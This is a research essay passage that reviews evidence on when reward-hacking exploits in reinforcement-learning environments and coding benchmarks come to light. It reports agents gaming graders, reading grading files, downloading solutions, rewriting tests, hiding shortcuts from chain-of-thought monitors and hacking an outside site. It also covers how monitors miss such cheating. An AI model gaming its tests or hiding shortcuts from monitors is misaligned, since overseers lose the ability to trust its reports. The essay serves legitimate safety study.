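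They then repeated a much-cited study of DDPG, another learning algorithm, using a different implementation. They could not reproduce two of its three recommendations, because the settings the original study ranked first now only tied with others. With five runs per setting, there may have been too little data to tell the tied settings apart. But 23 papers in their literature review had treated different implementations as interchangeable, so the problem could affect other comparisons.

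This method shows that the programs differ, but not which one is wrong. It also can't reveal a flaw in an environment they all use. To find such a flaw, researchers need an independently written version of the environment, such as SMAClite, Michalski and colleagues' imitation of SMAC.

### Physical trials and configuration files

A physical trial compares a simulator with the thing it imitates, so it can expose a flaw that every simulated test shares, but it doesn't identify the cause. Kadian and colleagues had to switch individual settings on and off to show that sliding was responsible. Atari games have no equivalent trial, because a high score has no single counterpart outside the game.

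Reading the configuration takes less work, but the reader has to know which setting matters and confirm that the program uses it. FGPrompt's code included a file that switched sliding off, and someone searching quickly might have found that file and not checked whether the program used it.

Reading also can't show how much a mismatch matters. Moumni and colleagues found that the documentation for their electric-car benchmark described 17 inputs to the agents' neural networks, but the networks received only 13. The missing inputs described the power available at each station. When the researchers compared networks with 13 and 17 inputs in the same 499 situations, the networks chose different actions about 16 per cent of the time. But with seven random seeds, they detected no difference in waiting times, completed charges, energy delivered or cars served.

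### Checks that must always hold

An invariant is a condition that should hold whatever the agent does. The missing inputs were one of five silent defects that Moumni and colleagues report, and each breaks a simple invariant:

| Defect | Invariant |
|---|---|
| Station breakdowns and agents' choices shared one stream of random numbers | The same seed gives every agent the same breakdowns |
| A limit on rewards stayed on in a test meant to run without it | Switching a change off reproduces the old behaviour exactly |
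| The code rescaled a distance twice | Each part of the reward stays within its stated range |
| A counter recorded the same rejection every second, inflating the total up to 125 times | One rejected car adds one rejection |
| The networks received 13 inputs instead of 17 | The number of inputs matches the documentation |

Moumni and colleagues turned these and three further checks into a checklist, and found two new defects with it when they later reran the benchmark. One was a malformed list of permitted actions, which wasn't silent because it crashed the program. The other kept cars in the charging stations after they had finished, so the stations appeared full in 585 consecutive records.

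The checklist missed three other faults, which the researchers found by inspecting the software more broadly. Parallel copies of the program ignored a setting and simulated three traffic periods instead of one, a results file had no column headings, and a fault corrupted a test's recorded output. All three arose in running the experiments or recording their output, which the checklist didn't cover. The checklist detected one silent fault in the project that produced it, which is little evidence of how well it would work elsewhere.

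Gou and Lu tested invariants on a larger scale by deliberately creating faults. They trained PPO agents on four simulated control tasks and corrupted the data passing between the environment and the training program with up to 23 kinds of fault, such as old observations, missing rewards and skipped steps. Each fault affected anywhere from one value to every value.

Checking the learning curves caught few faulty runs. Unless every value was wrong, requiring a minimum improvement caught at most one faulty run in ten, and comparing the run with ten fault-free runs caught at most 21 per cent. Testing the trained agents in a fault-free environment didn't help much either. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both checks, 723 produced agents that scored within the normal range or better. Most of these faults had changed the training run without noticeably harming the agent, although faults in the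 rewards also made the logged returns wrong.

The method that worked was a step ledger, in which the environment's side and the trainer's side each record what they send and receive at every step, and a program compares the two records. Gou and Lu used it on 585 faulty runs and it detected the fault in all of them, with no false alarms in 81 other runs. That result is partly true by definition, since they define such a fault as a difference between the two sides. The more useful finding is that the ledger added a median of only 3 per cent to training time on Pendulum. But it can't detect errors inside the environment. If the environment wrongly lets an agent slide along a wall, the ledger finds no difference because both records contain the same position.

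### Auditing more than a hundred environments

The *Avalon-M1* team combined several of these methods during training. Every one to three days, they checked between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions from 147 environments for broken invariants, crashes and suspicious commands, such as attempts to read the grading files. They also checked whether many sessions had exactly the same score. In one environment, where agents wrote an interpreter for a programming language, 53 of 225 sessions scored 28.74, which was 75 per cent of the best honest score. A program could earn exactly 28.74 by printing "error" for every test.

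Researchers rebuilt the agent's work from the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment and examined what it did. In one task, the agent had to write a database server in Rust, but its Rust program only started a server written in Python.

Some of the run's 305 fixes dealt with problems other than exploits. The most common problem, found in 60 of the 114 repositories, was that an environment revealed some form of the answer. But 49 repositories needed fixes for failures that ended sessions early, and 34 had broken tasks or marked work incorrectly. Some of these errors would have lowered scores.

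Blocking one route to the answer often led agents to find another. After the team removed the correct solutions from the version history of one set of coding tasks, agents downloaded them from GitHub in 24 of the 66 sessions in one audit. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The team reports that it first found many kinds of problem by examining what agents did, not by reviewing code.

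### What automated auditors miss

Language models can now do much of this checking, but they also make errors. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used them to audit tasks in which a model has to fix a bug in a real program and a set of tests determines whether it succeeded. One model tried to write wrong fixes that passed the tests. Rajan then ran each fix and the correct one on the same inputs to see whether they behaved differently.

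Wrong fixes from Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests for 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate was 57.8 per cent. Both models saw part of the correct fix, which an agent in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5's rate was 32.0 per cent. These rates count a fix as wrong if it behaves differently from the correct one on any input, even one the bug report never mentions. Counting only differences on inputs in the report, the rates with the correct fix partly visible were 8.2 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 per cent for Sonnet 5.5.

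A task that accepts wrong fixes may receive few of them. Rajan examined 873 fixes that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding model, and a language model classified 6.9 per cent of them as wrong. Among 1,344 passing fixes by leading models on the DeepSWE benchmark, 0.9 per cent were confirmed wrong, which Rajan treats as a lower bound. No person checked the verdicts in either audit.

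The automated auditors went wrong at several stages:

- When Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the correct fix, 31 per cent of the supposed exploits that passed the tests were the correct fix itself.
- Of the new tests that a model wrote to block wrong fixes, 61.9 per cent rejected the correct fix too.
- After Rajan discarded those tests, a model acting as judge was still wrong in 38 per cent of the cases where it said a test blocked a wrong fix and running the test could settle the matter.

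Automated attacks also missed weak grading. An AI agent spent up to an hour attacking the grader for each of 61 scientific tasks and fooled none of them. Rajan then corrupted correct answers to 40 tasks in simple ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong answers, including one that gave full marks when the key results were not numbers. The attacking agent had looked for shortcuts that an agent might take, so it missed fields that the graders never read.

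Rajan's own software contained two silent faults. One made the repair program read the wrong file, so 19 of the 20 wrong fixes it tried to block in later runs were not the ones Rajan had verified. The other made the software apply only the parts of a fix that fitted and run the tests anyway. The first version of the audit had reported that 28.6 per cent of the tasks accepted wrong fixes and that 9 of 11 weak tasks had been repaired. Running every fix and every test lowered the share of tasks that accepted wrong fixes to 22.4 per cent, and confirmed only one of the seven repairs that the judge had credited on tasks with a real weakness.

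## Do the cases refute the claim that exploits surface at low capability?

The cases refute the claim in the strong form that Narayanan and Kapoor gave it, in which any over-literal system fails its early tests. Several agents did well on their tests because of a flaw, and other researchers then relied on the results. The cases don't refute Shah's weaker expectation that people will see many of the problems in advance. Most of the failures came after an agent had found the flaw. The usual records didn't show it, or nobody looked, or somebody fixed it and it came back. The cases are much less informative about whether weak agents miss flaws that stronger ones find, and experiments in which researchers deliberately varied an agent's ability are better evidence on that.

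### Where the premises held and where they failed

| Flaw | Did weak agents find it? | Did the usual records show it? | How soon did someone look? | Did the correction last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games repeat exactly | Yes | No | About a year | Partly: most programs still default to random starts |
| StarCraft battles on a map start identically | Untested | No | Three years | Partly: researchers still use both versions |
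| Agents slide along walls | Some did | No: the efficiency score stopped at 1 | The same year | No |
| Ant's contact forces stuck at zero | No agent needed to | Yes, in the observations | About a year | No: a user met it again in 2022 |
| GPU timer ignored other streams | Untested | Yes, in the size of the speedups | Within months | In that paper, yes |

The Brute is limited evidence that weak agents find flaws. It is a crude program and it exploited the emulator's repetition straight away, but its designers wrote it to do that. The evolved agent that Hausknecht and Stone named memorizing-NEAT is a better test, because nobody designed it to memorise. Both agents' scores looked like ordinary skill.

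Wall sliding gives mixed evidence on whether weak agents benefit from exploits. It did nothing for the weakest image-goal agents, but even the oldest agents that followed written directions gained a lot from it. The failure to correct the problem is clearer, since sliding inflated a new result four years after researchers had exposed it.

The robot-control faults provide little evidence about whether weak agents find flaws, because no agent had to find anything. They do show that an easily visible fault can go unnoticed for a long time, since anyone who printed Ant's observations could have seen the zeros.

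The timing fault is the strongest evidence for the claim. The false speedup was enormous, the programs were public, and outsiders needed only to re-time a few of them to expose it. But the size of the speedup helped, because a timing error that made every program look 10 per cent faster would have given nobody a reason to check.

Two smaller findings count against the idea that weak agents reveal every flaw. The Atari score counter that resets at one million affects only agents good enough to reach that score. In Rajan's audit of coding tasks, the stronger model produced wrong fixes that passed the tests on a share of tasks more than twice as large as the weaker model's. Rajan had asked both models to look for such fixes, so the audit compared their ability to find them and didn't measure their inclination to do so unasked.

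### An experiment on the size of the agent

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran the main early experiment on capability. They took four environments and wrote nine flawed rewards for them. Each agent trained on a flawed reward, called the proxy, and the researchers also scored it on the reward they really wanted, which it never received. The environments were:

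- a traffic simulator, in which the agent drives some of the cars on a highway
- an epidemic simulator based on Austin, Texas, in which it raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules
- the Atari game Riverraid, in which it flies a plane over a river
- a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, to whom it gives insulin

"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" mainly varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, it also varied how long the Riverraid agent trained, how precisely the traffic agent could set its acceleration, and how much disease testing the epidemic agent could rely on.

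With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned a lower true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. At some network size, the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward falls.

The clearest example involves cars joining a highway from a ramp. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars and slowed the others slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Invented numbers show why this pays:

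- One car merges with 20 others, and all 21 travel at 20 metres per second. The average is 20.
- The car stops on the ramp, and the other 20 travel at 22. The average is 20 × 22 / 21 ≈ 21.

The average speed goes up, but the passenger in the stopped car never arrives. The threshold was low in absolute terms because all these networks were small. Pan and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of four units as their example of acceptable behaviour in this task. They labelled 23 policies for the task, seven of them as bad.

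Someone who had tested only the small networks would have concluded that the reward worked. This is a counterexample to the premise that weak agents find the flaw, and it involves no deception. The proxy also didn't look obviously bad in most cases. Over 30 runs of each trained agent, proxy and true reward usually rose and fell together, and they moved in opposite directions only in the merging task.

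The result is narrower than it appears. Three of the four sudden changes were in the traffic simulator. The fourth was in the epidemic simulator, where the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept hospital use and average restrictions low. Some readers would call these early restrictions good policy, and they count as a failure only because the true reward included a political penalty for acting before the public could see a reason to. Larger networks did no harm with the other four proxies, but with one of them, longer training did. A Riverraid agent with too small a penalty for jerky flying improved on both the proxy and true rewards at first, then lost true reward as training went on.

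The exploit in this experiment is also visible to anyone watching, since a car parked on a ramp is as easy to see as a boat going in circles. Pan and colleagues tried to automate the watching by comparing each policy's choices with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so 50 per cent is chance. No detector did well on every task. One scored 88.9 per cent on a traffic task but 45.2 on the epidemic task, and another scored 88.1 on the epidemic task but 57.1 on a different traffic task.

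Almost all of this evidence concerns rewards that the researchers had written badly on purpose. The one software bug turned up by accident, when some Riverraid agents that were rewarded for surviving without shooting found a way to halt the plane at the start of a level while the game kept running. Pan and colleagues don't relate this exploit to network size, so their thresholds are evidence about environment bugs only by analogy.

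### Do stronger language models cheat more?

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives conflicting answers, partly because the studies count different things. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail, so every pass is a cheat. More capable models generally cheated more on the harder benchmark, where GPT-5, the best performer, cheated on 54 per cent of tasks in one version and 76 per cent in another. But newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. The cheating rate also depends on more than ability, since a change of prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent on one set of simpler problems.

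Comparing the same model before and after reinforcement learning removes many of the differences between companies' models. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested four such pairs in eight settings, including one where a sales assistant can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In every pair, the trained model exploited the task more often, by between 32 and 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the coding settings and 43 per cent in the others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning, on identical tasks. The exploit rate was 0.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, as quoted in the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

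Reinforcement learning changes a model's inclinations as well as its abilities, so these pairs can't separate the two. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues do report that in some of the more complicated settings, the untrained models struggled to make enough progress for cheating to be possible, which is how an exploit can go unnoticed in a weak agent. There is little evidence on model size itself. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes larger and coding-specialised models as more vulnerable, but the three models in its transfer test had seven or eight billion parameters each. *EvalSafetyGap* declines to infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models, and warns against pooling their rates.

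*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. Its agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. They could run tests of each feature but never saw the tests that combined features. The paper defines reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates, and weaker models had larger gaps. Some of that was plainly exploitation, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs. But a weak model that honestly builds each feature and fails to connect them also has a gap, so the measure mixes cheating with poor work. The problem was worst in weak models, as the early-detection claim implies, but it didn't show in the visible test scores that a developer would normally check, which were near-perfect for nearly every model.

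The newest models don't fit a simple upward trend either. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from a 25-scenario benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were at 4.1 per cent, and several other companies' models were in double figures. More capable models evidently don't have to cheat more, but the 25 scenarios can't show whether developers removed the inclination to cheat or only its familiar forms.

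### Warnings within a single training run

An exploit can also appear early or late in a single model's training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes three phases in two models learning to code. For about ten steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, but from about step 25 they returned to cheating and succeeded. The pattern held across five random seeds for both models. Clumsy cheating did come before skilled cheating, as people who expect gradual progress would predict. But a researcher who looked only at step 20 would have seen two models that had apparently stopped cheating.

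EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn the exploits in a set of about 750 coding problems unless prompted to look for them. GPT-OSS models learned to cheat much more readily after training on examples of cheating. An environment may therefore contain many exploitable bugs even if one model family has not exploited them.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a warning sign that appears before the behaviour. They trained a coding model against an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes and kept a complete set for evaluation. The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 86 per cent, so the model would have seemed to be improving to anyone watching only the training reward. On the complete tests, the pass rate peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12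 per cent.

At intervals they also showed the model a finished solution and asked whether it was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and why. The model became good at these questions before it began to cheat often. Versions that answered well but still cheated little went on to cheat a lot. In one task, the model submitted an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with. At step 40 the model treated this as a legitimate answer, and by step 140 it acknowledged in its reasoning that the problem was unsolved but the tests would pass anyway.

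This lends some support to the early-detection claim, as does *SimHack* (2026), which uses a few reference runs to predict when at least half of a model's attempts will be cheats. But Beigi and colleagues knew where the loopholes were and had better tests to check against, while people who don't know that their environment has a flaw lack both.

The same experiments give reasons to doubt that corrections last. When Beigi and colleagues closed some loopholes, the model exploited those still open. When they used the complete tests to reward it, it mostly stopped cheating, but it could still answer the questions about exploits, and it quickly resumed cheating when they restored the incomplete tests. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an earlier experiment in which models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite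 their own reward in less than 1 per cent of cases. Neither retraining nor training for harmlessness eliminated this behaviour. The review adds that the training sequence was artificial and may not arise naturally.

### When the reasoning stops mentioning the shortcut

Unlike Atari agents, language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can reveal that they are cheating. How much it reveals depends on the model. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, GPT-OSS and Kimi K2.5 both learned to cheat reliably on coding tasks, but only GPT-OSS usually wrote something like "let's cheat" first.

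Training can also remove the sign. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent rarer, while solution features associated with cheating became 26 per cent more common.

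If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, a run that began with 100 of them would have gone like this:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that counted only the admitted shortcuts would have recorded a drop of about 10 per cent, while the true number of shortcuts rose by a quarter. Searching for suspicious words would have been even less accurate.

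This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model, and one run is not much to generalise from. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, the model's mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop. Trying to correct an exploit can therefore leave it in place while removing the evidence of it. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the safety report on Google's stated policy, which is to avoid training directly against its monitors.

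Even when the sign of an exploit is intact, reviewers can miss it. Zhong and colleagues gave records of cheating to language models acting as monitors, which caught 86 to 89 per cent of it on the simpler problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the harder ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on one researcher's use of two Claude models, says AI reviewers are much more likely to miss cheating unless told what kind to look for. Its author expects developers to fix the easily noticed kinds fairly quickly and doubts that commercial incentives will fix the rest. If that is right, the remaining exploits will increasingly be hard to notice.

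### Low stakes, no harm, and a real robot

Defenders of the early-detection claim have good replies to the benchmark cases. One is that little was at stake in them, so it would be odd to judge high-stakes work by them, just as it would be odd to judge aviation or medicine by the standards of a hobby.

That excuse doesn't apply to the environments in which companies train language models. The stakes there are high, yet the *Avalon-M1* team still had to merge hundreds of fixes. Flaws in an environment can also have consequences outside it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* discusses a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The incident drew attention to automatically graded training tasks, many of which seemed to be malformed or impossible and so mainly taught models to cheat.

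Researchers at Anthropic then deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. It cheated freely on graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model when a user asked for help with a terrorist plot or urged it to escape. It would do such things only if the prompt presented them as a graded task. This is somewhat reassuring, but the cheating did carry over to graded tasks the model hadn't trained on.

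Another reply is that people found every benchmark flaw before it did any harm. This is true, but the agents couldn't have done much harm anyway. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually repair the objective. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective based on outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, where an incompetent agent would have trouble getting a single change accepted.

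The proof assumes that the agent finds the best possible policy and that nobody revises the objective, so it doesn't predict what real systems will do. It does show that we should expect weak agents to have a harmless record whether or not stronger agents are dangerous. By the odds formula given earlier for clean test records, such a record should barely change our estimate of that danger.

Sliding gives defenders of the claim a stronger argument. Researchers ran their agents on a physical robot the same year the simulator appeared, and the real walls exposed the problem. This is very close to the process Narayanan and Kapoor describe, where a trial in a fairly safe setting reveals what earlier tests missed. But the agents trained with sliding did no worse on the robot than the others, so finding the cause took a research project, and an owner wouldn't have noticed it just by watching a robot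 misbehave.

### "Enough of the right kinds of measurement"

Narayanan has another answer, which is harder to refute. In April 2025 the magazine *Asterisk* published *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked whether he was assuming that a clear warning would come before it was too late. He said yes, and that if none came, the most likely reason would be that "we weren't doing enough of the right kinds of measurement".

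The benchmark cases support this diagnosis. The audits of Ant and of the StarCraft battles, for example, needed only techniques that already existed when the flaws appeared. Beigi and colleagues' questions are a newer example of a measurement that can show signs of a problem when the ordinary score doesn't.

But it also changes the claim to "exploits come to light early if people measure the right things early", which almost no missed exploit could refute. Defenders could make the new claim testable by naming the measurements in advance, but this is hard to do well because people who use a bad measure generally think it is a good one. For example, navigation researchers had adopted a carefully argued measure of efficiency, and its cap hid the impossible shortcuts.

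Cotra's doubts were about pace. Companies might use AI mainly to speed up AI research and put little effort into products, so the outside world would see few early versions of what was coming. A few missing abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes, might also reach human level and remove many kinds of unreliability at once. Cotra would prefer that each new job require a lot of new data, because harms would then appear first in smaller forms, with many chances to respond. But Cotra thought it plausible that things would end up near the opposite extreme.

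Narayanan gave three reasons for expecting continuity: it is the default, people can make it more likely by how they organise research, and without it policy is in a very bad place, because arguing for costly precautions starts to resemble arguing for preparations for aliens who might land tomorrow. The third is a reason to want warnings, but it isn't evidence that they will come. Narayanan said that if companies were rapidly handing broad decisions to AI systems internally, this would be evidence against gradual change and would substantially change Narayanan's views. Both supported making companies disclose enough for outsiders to tell whether this is happening.

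### Why the known cases give no rate

A collection of known cases can't show what share of exploits come to light early, because it includes only the ones somebody found. Nine known flaws could be nine out of ten or nine out of 900.

The delays are misleading for a similar reason. A flaw introduced in 2025 that takes five years to find will be missing from a list compiled in 2026, so the recent flaws on the list always seem to have been found quickly.

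Lists of amusing exploits overstate how often exploits leave a visible sign, because people share stories like the boat going in circles, where they can see what went wrong, and not ones like the time limit in Atlantis. A collection of silent inflation cases has the opposite bias, since it leaves out every flaw that the original researchers noticed and reported. Comparing the lengths of the two lists would therefore only measure what their compilers were looking for.

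Planting flaws, as Gou and Lu did, gives a rate because the total is known, but only for the kinds of fault planted. For flaws that nobody planted, two teams could audit the same software independently and see how far their findings overlap:

estimated total = flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B / flaws found by both

If one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and five are the same, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 30 remain. The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. When some are much more obvious than others, both teams find the obvious ones, so the overlap is large and the estimate is too low.

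### Nothing was hiding

None of the agents in the game, navigation and robot-control cases was hiding anything, and the GPU programs' exploits were in code that anyone could read. Flaws still lasted for years, which suggests that exploits could be even harder to find when a system tries to conceal them.

Silence in a language model's reasoning doesn't prove concealment either. In Google's run, the penalty discouraged mentions of shortcuts, which is enough to explain why the model mentioned fewer. But current models can at least take their audience into account. Zvi quotes a passage in which Gemini 4 Argon decides against hijacking a compiler because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper.
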